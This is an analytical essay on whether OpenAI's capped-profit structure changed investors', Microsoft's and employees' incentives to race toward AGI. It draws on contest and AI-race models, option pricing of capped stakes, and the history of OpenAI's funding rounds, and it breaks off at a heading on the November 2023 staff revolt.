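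Studies of prize design mostly support the idea that flatter rewards mean less effort. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) proves that an organizer who wants effort should give the whole prize to the winner. There are exceptions. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) reports that for some kinds of luck, roughly those where extreme strokes are common, the organizer gets the most effort by paying everyone equally except whoever comes last. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) finds that when two unequal players compete on several fronts at once, an organizer who wants effort may have to split the prize unless one player wins by a large enough margin.

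AGI research may well be a contest between unequal labs that depends on rare breakthroughs, so these exceptions matter for proposals that labs share their winnings, but they matter less for a profit cap. The organizers in these studies move a fixed sum from first place to lower places, which widens some gaps between prizes and narrows others. A cap takes money from first place and gives none of it to second place, so it can only narrow the gap between them.

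### Haste and gambling

A holder can want speed without caring who wins, because money is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a capped payout of $1 billion that arrives five years from now is worth $497 million today.

Ordinary shareholders face the same discount, but the company may grow while they wait. If its value rises by 15 percent a year, a delay costs them nothing. A fixed cap removes that compensation for any holder who will reach the cap anyway. On $275 billion of claims, each month of delay would cost holders about $3.2 billion in present value, even if second place were worth $500 billion and they had no reason to care about finishing first. The escalator would have reversed the effect, because a claim that grows by 20 percent a year gains about 4 percent in present value for each year of waiting, as long as OpenAI can eventually pay it.

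The cap is more helpful in discouraging gambles. Suppose OpenAI could follow a careful plan that is certain to earn $200 billion, or a reckless one that earns $5 trillion if it works and nothing if it fails. Suppose also that holders care only about their average payout, and that their claims again total $275 billion. The table shows how likely the reckless plan would have to be to succeed before holders preferred it. The other row repeats the calculation for a company whose careful plan earns only $20 billion.

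| What the careful plan earns | Chance of success needed without a cap | Chance needed with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4% | 73% |
| $20 billion | 0.4% | 7% |

The cap raises the required chance of success about 18-fold in both rows, so OpenAI is right in this example that capped investors have less reason to chase unlimited value. But the cap makes investors cautious only once their holdings are worth close to the maximum. Investors in a struggling company would still accept a plan that fails nine times out of ten, because they have little to lose and could gain a lot before reaching the cap.

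### What models of AI races add

In a Tullock contest, a lab that tries harder only spends more. The main worry about AGI is that such a lab would also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that problem, which several later papers extend or cite.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1−e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it also measures the prize gap, which is the share of the winner's payoff that a team loses by coming second.

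Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that is more than 1.

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Lowering e to one half removes the risk. With five teams, the same change only lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. If the two teams in the first case know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

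Narrowing the gap between the winner's and the loser's payoffs always makes Armstrong's race safer, as long as the gap shrinks relative to the prize. Armstrong's teams go faster by putting the winnings at risk. Halving both payoffs therefore halves both what a team gains by hurrying and what it stands to lose, so the teams behave as before. In a Tullock contest, halving both payoffs does slow the labs, because effort still costs as much as it did.

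The cap's effect depends heavily on how much second place is worth. If first place is worth $5 trillion and second place $50 billion, e is 0.99 without a cap. If holders' claims are capped at $275 billion, they receive $275 billion for first place and $50 billion for second, so e is about 0.82. If all five teams in the earlier example had such caps and their holders made the decisions, the chance of disaster would fall only from 80 to 76 percent, even though the cap had removed 95 percent of the dollar gap between first and second place. If second place were worth $500 billion, holders would receive $275 billion either way, so e would be zero and every team would choose full safety.

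*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) came closest to modelling a profit cap. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. The paper added the pledged share, τ, to Armstrong's model, along with a number, d, for how much the firms dislike giving the money away. This number ranges from 0, if they value a donation as much as keeping the profit, to 1, if they consider it as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies e by (1−τ)/(1−τ × d).

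For example, if firms pledge half their winnings and consider donating them 40 percent as bad as a disaster, e is multiplied by 0.625. In the example with five teams, that lowers the risk from 80 to 68 percent. If firms pledge everything, they gain nothing by winning rather than losing, so they choose full safety. Bova and colleagues also found that firms are often better off with the clause, because a smaller share of the winnings from a safer race can be worth more than the full winnings from a race likely to end in disaster.

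OpenAI's cap lacked two features that this result depends on. The windfall clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, whereas OpenAI capped only its own investors' returns. The firms in the model also value the donated money equally no matter which of them wins. Profits above OpenAI's cap would have gone to its own nonprofit, which would have received nothing if Google had won, so people who cared about that nonprofit's work would still have had a strong reason to want OpenAI to come first.

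Tan applies prize-sharing to the decision to deploy. Two labs are ready to release an AGI worth V, which is safe with probability π. The lab that releases first pays a cost I and keeps a share 1−S of the value, and the other lab gets the remaining share S. A disaster does the same damage, D, to both labs, whoever caused it. D therefore doesn't affect whether a lab prefers to lead or follow, and each lab wants to be first once V exceeds I/((1−2S) × π).

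If I is $100 billion, π is one half and the loser gets nothing, labs rush to deploy once AGI is worth $200 billion. If the loser gets 40 percent, they wait until it is worth $1 trillion. If the labs share equally, nobody rushes. For a disaster that would cost each lab $1 trillion, Tan's formula implies that the loser must get 45 percent for the labs to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want. A profit cap also removes its holders' financial incentive to rush if their returns from first and second place would both exceed the cap.

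Tan concludes that even an enormous shared disaster would not deter anyone, but this depends on leaving out the possibility that if one lab waits, the other will too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes that possibility. In its model, two firms watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can slow down to the pace of safety research without losing out. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. This model is more realistic for most of the race, because firms see many of each other's releases and can respond to them, though Tan's may fit the last few weeks.

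Fudenberg and Koh do not model a cap, but their formulas suggest that a shared one could let firms sustain a slower pace at a lower risk of disaster. The boundaries between the three cases depend on α, the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β, the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Suppose the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. With α = 2 and β = 1, firms can sustain a slower pace only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5 per unit of time. If caps made profits half as sensitive to both firms' capabilities, a rate of 0.25 would be enough. Taking a fixed percentage of everyone's profits would change nothing, as in Armstrong's model.

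Firms also need to be able to see whether their rivals have slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of a smaller prize. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. Part of the industry's eventual value goes to the leader as a prize, and the labs keep the rest whoever leads. In the model, cutting the prize from 50 to 25 percent of the total value reduces the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable from 50 to 8.4 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 48.7 percent.

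That reduction applies to all three labs. When only one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it applied to every lab. OpenAI's cap applied only to OpenAI and would not have cut its research nearly so far, so this effect is probably an upper limit in Gan's model.

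In Gan's model, labs still have a reason to hurry even when the prize doesn't depend on speed. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce this hazard before a lab accepts the delay. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the required reduction is 0.083 in the full race and 0.0075 without the contest. At an impatient investor's rate of 15 percent, the same formula gives about 0.11 in the full race, if the contest is as strong as before, and about 0.035 without it. At that higher rate, a cap that removed all rivalry would still leave just under a third of the pressure to hurry.

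Gan's figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model also assumes each lab's research and safety shares stay constant, and it ignores what labs earn from customers during the race.

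### What the models leave out

Each of these models treats a lab as one player with one payoff. But stakes at OpenAI differed widely, so a cap could eliminate the prize gap for one group without changing it for another.

People also race for reasons other than money. Tan includes one, the "saviour premium": people who believe their lab is safer than its rival gain from finishing first because they prevent a disaster the rival might cause. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two labs' chances of success. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and OpenAI's staff thought their lab five percentage points safer than Google, the premium would be $500 billion, more than all the capped claims together. A profit cap does not reduce this premium, which grows with the size of the danger.

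An experiment with human participants suggests the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices came from early momentum, their opponents' actions and fear of falling behind. Their measured attitudes to risk did not explain the choices. The experiment did not vary the size of the prize, so it cannot show that a cap would fail, but a cap on investors' returns might not reduce the fear of falling behind.

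The models also treat the prize and the danger as known. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people think and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, persuading labs that the prize is smaller could slow them as much as capping it. The models also differ in who suffers a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the team that caused it by ignoring safety, so each team has a private reason for caution that is missing from Tan's model.

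A cap also has to be credible. Bova and colleagues note that a company with enormous profits might have the power to escape its promises. If investors expect someone to lift the cap before it binds, they will want the company to behave as if there were no cap.

Finally, a lab in these models can always fund the effort it wants to make. OpenAI had to raise billions of dollars to race at all, and it had to raise them from investors whose returns would be capped. If the cap made a stake in OpenAI less attractive, it could have slowed the company by leaving it short of money, even if its staff wanted to win just as much.

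## How did investors price a capped stake?

If the cap made a stake in OpenAI less attractive, investors should have paid less for it or asked for more in return. Option theory gives a rough estimate of the discount. The prices investors paid are harder to interpret, because OpenAI never sold capped and uncapped stakes at the same time.

### A stake minus an option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike price. An option to buy a stake for $1 billion is worth $2 billion on the day it expires if the stake is then worth $3 billion. If the stake is then worth only $900 million, the option is worth nothing because nobody would use it.

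OpenAI's cap worked in the same way. An investor with a $1 billion cap was in the same position as someone who owned an ordinary stake and had given the nonprofit a call option on it with a strike price of $1 billion. If V is what an ordinary stake would pay and K is the cap, the holder receives:

min(V, K) = V − max(V − K, 0)

The last term is the payoff of the nonprofit's option. If the ordinary stake would have paid $3 billion, the option pays $2 billion and the investor keeps $1 billion.

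Matt Levine, a Bloomberg finance columnist, imagined the nonprofit using this right. In the passage, which Willison quotes, OpenAI has built a superintelligence, and the board writes investors a check for their capped return, says goodbye and goes back to working for humanity.

The option also explains why people found the stakes hard to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* describes the profit participation units as "a sort of weird stock/bond hybrid". The stake behaves like a share when OpenAI's value is far below the cap, because the nonprofit's option is then worth almost nothing. If the value is far above the cap, the stake pays a fixed sum, more like a bond.

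### What the cap should have cost

The cost of the cap, as a share of the stake's value, is the value of the option divided by the value of an ordinary stake. The usual way to value an option is the Black-Scholes formula:

- Option value = V × N(d1) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d2)
- d1 = [ln(V/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)
- d2 = d1 − σ√T

V is now the value of the ordinary stake today, T is the number of years until the payout, and r is the interest rate. N(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the stake's yearly returns vary. Higher volatility makes the option more valuable, because its owner gains from extreme successes but loses no more from extreme failures than from ordinary ones.

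Suppose an investor pays $1 for a stake that would be worth $1 without a cap. The cap is 100x, the payout comes in ten years, the interest rate is 4 percent and the volatility is 80 percent. Then d1 is −0.397 and d2 is −2.927. The first term of the formula is 0.346 and the second is 0.115, so the option is worth 23 cents and the cap costs the investor 23 percent of the stake's value.

The table repeats this illustration for other caps and volatilities.

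| Cap multiple | Cost at 50% volatility | Cost at 60% volatility | Cost at 80% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 30x | 6% | 15% | 39% |
| 20x | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 7x | 25% | 37% | 60% |

The 20x row corresponds to Microsoft's 2019 investment and the 7x row to its $92 billion claim as a whole. The 30x row shows the escalator's possible effect after eight years, when yearly increases of 20 percent would raise a 7x cap to about 30x. At 60 percent volatility, that reduces the cost of Microsoft's cap from 37 to 15 percent. If the escalator covered Microsoft's whole claim, it restored more than half of the value lost to the cap.

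At 80 percent volatility, the chance of exceeding the 100x cap in the model is only about 0.2 percent. This is the chance used for pricing, which assumes that every asset earns the interest rate on average. But in those cases an ordinary stake would be worth about 300 times the investment on average, so, as in the Pareto calculation, a cap that almost never binds can still greatly reduce what a stake is worth.

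These figures depend on a model that fits OpenAI badly. The volatility is a guess, and raising it from 50 to 80 percent increases the cost of a 100x cap about twentyfold. The model also assumes that value changes smoothly, whereas AGI might make it jump suddenly. Suppose a $1 stake has a one in 500 chance of paying $500 and otherwise pays nothing. Ignoring interest, it is worth $1, and a 100x cap removes 80 percent of that. A stake with a one in 50 chance of paying $50 is also worth $1, but the cap takes nothing from it.

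Black-Scholes also needs a payout date, which OpenAI's contracts lacked. It assumes that investors can trade the stake freely to offset their risk, but OpenAI (2025) warned in a July notice that any transfer of its equity without its written consent, even a pledge, was void. An investor who thought the cap was overpriced or underpriced therefore could not easily act on that view. The table is a rough guide to which caps were expensive, and its exact percentages are not very reliable.

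### What buyers paid

OpenAI's main sales of stakes were these:

| Date | Main buyers | Sum invested | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, first round | Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation, University of Michigan and others | $133 million from five known investors | Not announced |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | Not announced |
| March 2021 | Microsoft | $2 billion | Not announced |
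| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion | Not announced |
| October 2024 | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, MGX and others | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | SoftBank and others | $40 billion | $300 billion |

The details of the October 2024 round come from a New York Times report that Tsai (2024), in *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*, quotes. According to that report, the new valuation was nearly double the one from nine months earlier, which must therefore have been about $80 billion. The $300 billion figure from 2025 appears in the title of a podcast episode, Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*

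A valuation would have meant little in the earlier rounds, because Microsoft did not buy a fixed percentage of the company. Levine (2024), in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, explains what it bought, using figures from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's profits would go out in layers:

1. The first $194 million would go to earlier investors.
2. Of the next $17.3 billion, Microsoft would get 75 percent, enough to recover its $13 billion. Early investors and employees would get the rest.
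3. After that, Microsoft would get 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent.
4. Once Microsoft reached its cap, it would get nothing more. Levine has all further profits going to the nonprofit.

The layers partly clarify the order of payment. Early investors came first, but only for $194 million, a tiny fraction of their 100x claims. Of the first $100 billion, Microsoft would have received about $53 billion, compared with about $33.5 billion if all holders had shared in proportion to their target redemption amounts.

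Levine did not know Microsoft's cap, so he assumed for illustration that it was ten times the investment, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would then have reached its cap, and stopped receiving money, once OpenAI's total profits came to about $272 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, mistakenly treats this figure as an estimate of how far the old profit cap went, though it applies to only one holder and rests on a guessed cap. Its closeness to Schizer's $275 billion for all holders is a coincidence. By the same arithmetic, the $92 billion target that emerged at the trial would be reached at about $179 billion in total profits, before any increases from the escalator.

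### Why the prices don't reveal a discount

The discount for the cap can't be measured directly, because OpenAI didn't offer capped and uncapped stakes that were otherwise identical. Comparing prices from one funding round to the next doesn't help either, because OpenAI's technology, revenue and prospects changed far more between rounds than the caps did.

Investors could also have been compensated for the cap with a bigger stake instead of a lower price. The table of costs is based on a stake whose uncapped value equals the sum invested. With a 7x cap and 60 percent volatility, that stake would be worth 63 cents on the dollar, so a careful investor would ask for a bigger one. By the same model, the stake would need an uncapped value of about $2 for every dollar invested to be worth that dollar under the cap. Microsoft's 75 percent and 49 percent shares of profits may include such compensation,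 but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much.

Besides a share of profits, Microsoft was paying for its licence and for a large customer for its servers. In August 2024, when Apple and Nvidia were reportedly considering investments, *OpenAI's $100 billion mega deal doesn't make a lot of sense* (Hays, 2024) suggested that some technology companies were interested less in financial returns than in staying close to OpenAI and securing access to its models. Such a company might accept a cap that would put off a pension fund.

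The reported valuations are ambiguous because a price for "OpenAI" might or might not include the nonprofit's residual. Mowshowitz first took the $500 billion valuation of October 2025 to exclude the nonprofit's share, then corrected himself. By October 2024, buyers also had reason to expect the caps to disappear soon, so the $157 billion valuation partly reflected what they thought OpenAI would be worth without them.

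Investors said little in public about what the cap was worth to them. OpenAI had warned them, in a passage Levine quotes, to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. In court in 2026, Nadella said that Microsoft's investments had "worked out well because we took the risk", Bloomberg Law reported. The risk explains why Microsoft wanted a high maximum payout, but Nadella's remark doesn't show what the company would have paid for a higher one.

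### Money with conditions attached

The rounds of October 2024 and March 2025 provide better evidence, because investors wrote their dislike of the existing structure into the contracts.

Under the October 2024 terms, OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business. Otherwise the investors' $6.6 billion would turn into debt, and they would lose their share of OpenAI's future profits. Other accounts describe this as a right to demand a refund with interest, which would have left the choice to the investors.

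The March 2025 round had a shorter deadline. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI had to complete a restructuring by the end of 2025. About half of the $40 billion reportedly depended on it. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, puts the money at risk across both rounds at $26.6 billion plus interest. Subtracting the $6.6 billion from 2024 leaves $20 billion, which is consistent with the Axios figure.

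Lovely describes the conditions as a right to claw money back, but investors had not yet paid much of the 2025 money. SoftBank approved its final $22.5 billion only in October 2025, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. So SoftBank's main threat was to invest less.

Both conditions show that investors cared about the structure, but neither reveals a discount. The 2024 investors could convert their investment into a loan if the restructuring failed, which limited their losses. The 2025 condition reduced how much OpenAI would receive but, as far as public accounts show, not the price per share.

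The conditions also don't show what investors objected to. The restructuring OpenAI planned in 2024 would have ended the caps, replaced the profit participation units with ordinary shares and freed the company from the nonprofit's control. An investor who wanted any one of these changes had reason to demand the whole restructuring.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that investors would get ordinary shares without caps. The Information reported that OpenAI believed this met its commitments to investors such as Thrive and SoftBank. One investor called it the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". SoftBank released the rest of its money in October, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the plan to go ahead.

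Investors accepted a deal that removed OpenAI's caps but kept it under nonprofit control, which suggests that the caps, or the unusual units that came with them, bothered investors more than the nonprofit did. But nobody tested the opposite deal, in which OpenAI would have kept its caps and left the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit had also become less of a threat to investors since its board fired Altman in November 2023. Axios noted that almost all the board members had changed and that Altman now had much tighter control of the board.

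Investors may also have wanted ordinary shares so they could sell without waiting for OpenAI to distribute profits. The Information pointed out that lifting the caps reopened the possibility of a stock-market listing, which OpenAI's private investors generally wanted. An investor hoping to sell in 2027 might care more about a listing than about a cap of 100 times the investment.

It is unclear whether the newest investors had caps. In May, Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows were capped "until recently", which implies that the latest investors' were not. But The Information wrote at about the same time that OpenAI would remove the caps on its investors' returns, and seemed to include Thrive and SoftBank among those investors. Both could be right if the new investors held claims that would become uncapped shares after the restructuring.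 The clause that turned the 2024 money into debt fits that arrangement well.

### Did the cap make it harder to raise money?

In a letter to California's attorney general that Obsolete first reported in May 2025, OpenAI wrote that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI wanted the attorney general to allow its restructuring, so it had an incentive to describe its difficulties as serious. The passage Obsolete quotes includes no names or sums and does not expressly mention the profit cap.

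Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist and critic of OpenAI's restructuring, rejected the argument. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a 100x cap "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds".

Zingales is mostly right about a 100x cap, which takes almost nothing from a stake's value unless volatility is very high. But only the small first round had that cap. At 60 percent volatility, a 6x cap like the one Microsoft later had removes more than a third of a stake's value. An investor offered similar terms in 2025 would have had good reason to complain.

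Even if a cap makes a stake much less valuable to investors, a company can still raise the same amount by selling a larger stake. In the earlier example with a 7x cap, OpenAI would have had to sell a stake worth about $20 billion without the cap to raise $10 billion. At a valuation of $157 billion, that is 13 percent of the company instead of 6 percent. OpenAI could have afforded this once. In the $40 billion round of 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, the same terms would have required 27 percent of the company instead of 13 percent. Because OpenAI needed so much money so often, it had good reason to stop selling capped stakes.

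OpenAI did not necessarily have to lift the caps on stakes it had already sold. Mowshowitz accepts that future investors might insist on uncapped shares, but sees no reason for that to benefit Microsoft and other past investors. Levine had made a similar point in 2024, writing that OpenAI could become an ordinary for-profit company and still leave Microsoft with its strange claim on profits.

Levine also explained why OpenAI might prefer not to leave the old claims in place. Anyone buying new shares would have to work out how much those claims would take, which depends heavily on how well OpenAI does. Microsoft would get about 74 percent of OpenAI's lifetime profits if they were $10 billion, but about 9 percent if they were $1 trillion, because it would reach its $92 billion target. New investors would probably pay less for shares whose value depended on such a calculation. But investors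 price complicated claims all the time, so Mowshowitz's argument is stronger as far as fundraising is concerned. However, Microsoft could block the restructuring, so OpenAI may have had to remove the cap on Microsoft's stake to get its consent.

Mowshowitz also doubted that investors would have carried out their threats. He argued that people who had bought at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly ask for a refund when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. This is convincing for the 2024 investors, whose stakes had roughly tripled in value on paper. It also applies to SoftBank, although SoftBank was deciding whether to put in more money. Shares bought for $22.5 billion at a $300 billion valuation would be worth about $37.5 billion at $500 billion, so SoftBank would have given up a large gain by refusing to pay. But the $500 billion price probably assumed that the restructuring would succeed,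 and OpenAI might have been worth less if it had failed. OpenAI also needed SoftBank's cash urgently enough to take even a doubtful threat seriously.

Lovely, by contrast, reasoned that if investors pushed to have the caps removed, they must have seen a real chance of reaching them. The option calculation weakens this inference. In the 80 percent case, an investor should be willing to pay 23 percent of a stake's value to remove a cap that has a 0.2 percent chance of binding. Investors could therefore want the caps gone even if they thought they were very unlikely to reach them. Removing the caps would also come at the nonprofit's expense, which made it easy for investors to ask.

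The cap probably made it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money, but there is little evidence that it would have left the company short of funds. OpenAI filled both rounds while its old investors still had caps, though only by promising to change the structure.

### Was anyone near the cap by 2025?

No investor had reached the cap in cash payouts, because OpenAI was still losing money. Obsolete cites a projection that OpenAI would use up $115 billion in cash through 2029.

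Some holders did get rich before then by selling their stakes. In late 2024, SoftBank offered to buy shares from current and former employees, and Fortune (2024) reported that each could sell up to $10 million worth. But the money came from SoftBank, so the sales only transferred claims on OpenAI and didn't bring it any closer to paying them off.

On paper the answer is different. Without a cap, a first-round stake would have grown by this factor:

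(valuation now ÷ valuation in the first round) × fraction of the original percentage kept

The last part allows for dilution, the drop in each existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. Siegler quotes Microsoft's statement that it would have held 32.5 percent of OpenAI without the recent funding rounds, against roughly 27 percent with them. Those rounds alone reduced its percentage by about a sixth, and first-round investors had been through more rounds.

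In October 2025, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. A first-round investor who still held half of their original percentage would have reached 100x on paper if the first round had valued OpenAI at $2.5 billion or less. At the March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, the threshold would have been $1.5 billion. Either first-round valuation is plausible, since OpenAI was then a small laboratory. Some of the earliest investors may have been at or near their caps on paper, but this is only a guess without the 2019 valuation.

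The evidence for Microsoft is much better. In October 2024, Levine treated the $157 billion valuation as OpenAI's total future profit and calculated that Microsoft would receive about $81 billion of it, or 88 percent of its $92 billion target. A year later, Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for ordinary shares, which Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* values at about $135 billion. Even if the escalator had by then raised the whole target once, to $110 billion, the new shares were worth more than the old claim could have paid at that date.

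That exchange is the closest thing to a market price for a capped stake, although the two companies also renegotiated their licence and other terms in the same deal. Microsoft's 32.5 percent stake, before dilution, equals the share of profits that a $92 billion claim would receive if OpenAI's lifetime profits were about $283 billion, or that a $110 billion claim would receive if they were about $340 billion. If lifetime profits were $1 trillion, the old contract would have given Microsoft 9 to 11 percent. The exchange rate therefore made sense if OpenAI would earn roughly enough to pay off its capped holders and little more.

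The calculation also shows that a cap costs an investor more as the company succeeds. In 2023, a 7x cap at 60 percent volatility would have cost Microsoft 37 percent of the value of an ordinary stake. For October 2025, the cost rises to about 75 percent, assuming an ordinary stake worth $135 billion, a target fixed at $110 billion and another ten years to wait. If the target kept growing by 20 percent a year, the cost would still be about 43 percent. The higher cost gave Microsoft a reason to renegotiate terms it had accepted willingly when OpenAI was small, even though OpenAI was still years away from paying anyone in full.

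## Did the cap change anyone's incentive to race?

The cap probably did little to change anyone's incentive to race. It could slow OpenAI down only if the people who controlled its pace also expected returns above their caps, and few people at OpenAI fit that description. The early investors were closest to their caps but did not run the company, and Altman, who did, had almost no capped money at stake.

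### Investors who supplied the money

Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital and other financial investors decided how much to invest and on what conditions, but they had no vote on when OpenAI trained or released a model. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, the investors had to lobby for his return, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

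Some early investors were already near their caps. According to *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, Khosla and Hoffman invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. In late 2023, Thrive was planning to buy employees' stakes at a valuation of $86 billion, which gave the first investors a paper return of 86x. Khosla's $50 million investment was then worth $4.3 billion against a cap of $5 billion, so Khosla could gain at most another $700 million, however well OpenAI did.

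Sacra appears to have divided one valuation by the other, which ignores dilution. If Khosla had kept only half of its original percentage, its stake was worth about $2.15 billion and could still more than double before reaching the cap. But at the $300 billion valuation of March 2025, even the diluted stake would have been worth 150 times the investment if there were no cap. By then the first investors probably had little financial reason to care whether OpenAI came first or just did very well, though they still had a lot to lose if it collapsed.

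These investors did not set OpenAI's pace, so the cap could slow the company through them mainly by making them invest less. The table compares the last two large funding rounds before the caps ended with the first one afterwards. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from The Tech Portal's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO through draft S-1 submission to US SEC* (2026).

| Round | Sum raised | Valuation | Approximate share sold | Older holders' caps |
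|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4% | In force, removal planned |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% | In force, removal planned |
| Early 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% | Abolished |

OpenAI raised three times as much in 2026 as in 2025 while selling about the same share of itself, because its valuation was higher. The end of the caps may explain part of the increase in valuation. But investors were also paying far more than before for shares in OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which never had such a cap. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

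A cap can strengthen the incentive to race if investors receive a larger stake in return for accepting it. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million with a 7x cap, so they can receive at most $70 million. An ordinary stake would pay $20 million if OpenAI came second and $30 million if it came first. If OpenAI doubles the stake to make up for the cap, the payouts become $40 million and $60 million, so coming first rather than second earns the investor an extra $20 million instead of $10 million. The investor would still gain nothing from any further success once the payout reached $70 million.

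### Microsoft's fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI than any other investor. It had no seat on the board in 2023, but it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's pace depended on how much computing power Microsoft supplied.

In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an internal email that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built its personal computer in the 1980s with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier that later replaced IBM as the industry's leader. Musk's lawyers showed the email to the jury in 2026 as evidence that Microsoft had commercial motives.

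The Next Web concludes from the email that Microsoft invested because Nadella thought Microsoft would otherwise become irrelevant. The email doesn't show that this was the reason for the first $3 billion, which Microsoft had committed by March 2021, before the email. It is a more plausible reason for the $10 billion investment of January 2023, nine months after the email.

The profit cap did not reduce the fear of falling behind in AI. If falling behind would have cost Microsoft $500 billion in market value (an invented figure), avoiding that loss would have been worth more than five times the $92 billion it could receive on its OpenAI stake.

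Microsoft's cloud and product sales also fell outside the cap. In October 2025, as the caps ended, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2026). That is nearly three times Microsoft's $92 billion cap, although it would be revenue for Microsoft rather than profit, and OpenAI may never pay all of it.

Nadella wanted Microsoft to stay at the front of AI, which didn't necessarily require OpenAI to win. Microsoft later released three models of its own that compete with OpenAI's. While Microsoft depended on OpenAI's technology, it had reason to push OpenAI forward whether its returns were capped at 6x, 100x or not at all.

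### Employees could sell long before the cap

OpenAI's researchers and engineers directly affected its pace by how hard they worked and whether they objected to a rushed release. Their profit participation units were capped, but OpenAI sometimes let them sell units in a tender offer, so they didn't have to wait for it to pay out profits.

In a tender offer, an employee's gain depends on what buyers will pay at the time. A cap lowers the price because the buyer takes over a claim with an upper limit. But as long as the cap is far from being reached, the price still nearly doubles when OpenAI's valuation doubles. Employees therefore had a reason to want OpenAI to look like the leader before the next sale, whether or not it ever built AGI.

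The gains could be very large. Thrive's 2023 offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Mint reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was planning an offer at a valuation of $852 billion. Without dilution, units that sold for $1 million in the first offer would sell for about $10 million in the second.

OpenAI also had to match what uncapped companies paid. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) describes that average as the highest of any technology startup in history and attributes it to competition for AI staff. If OpenAI made up for the cap by granting more units, employees had more to gain from ordinary success than they would have without a cap, like the investor with the doubled stake.

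### The staff revolt of November 2023

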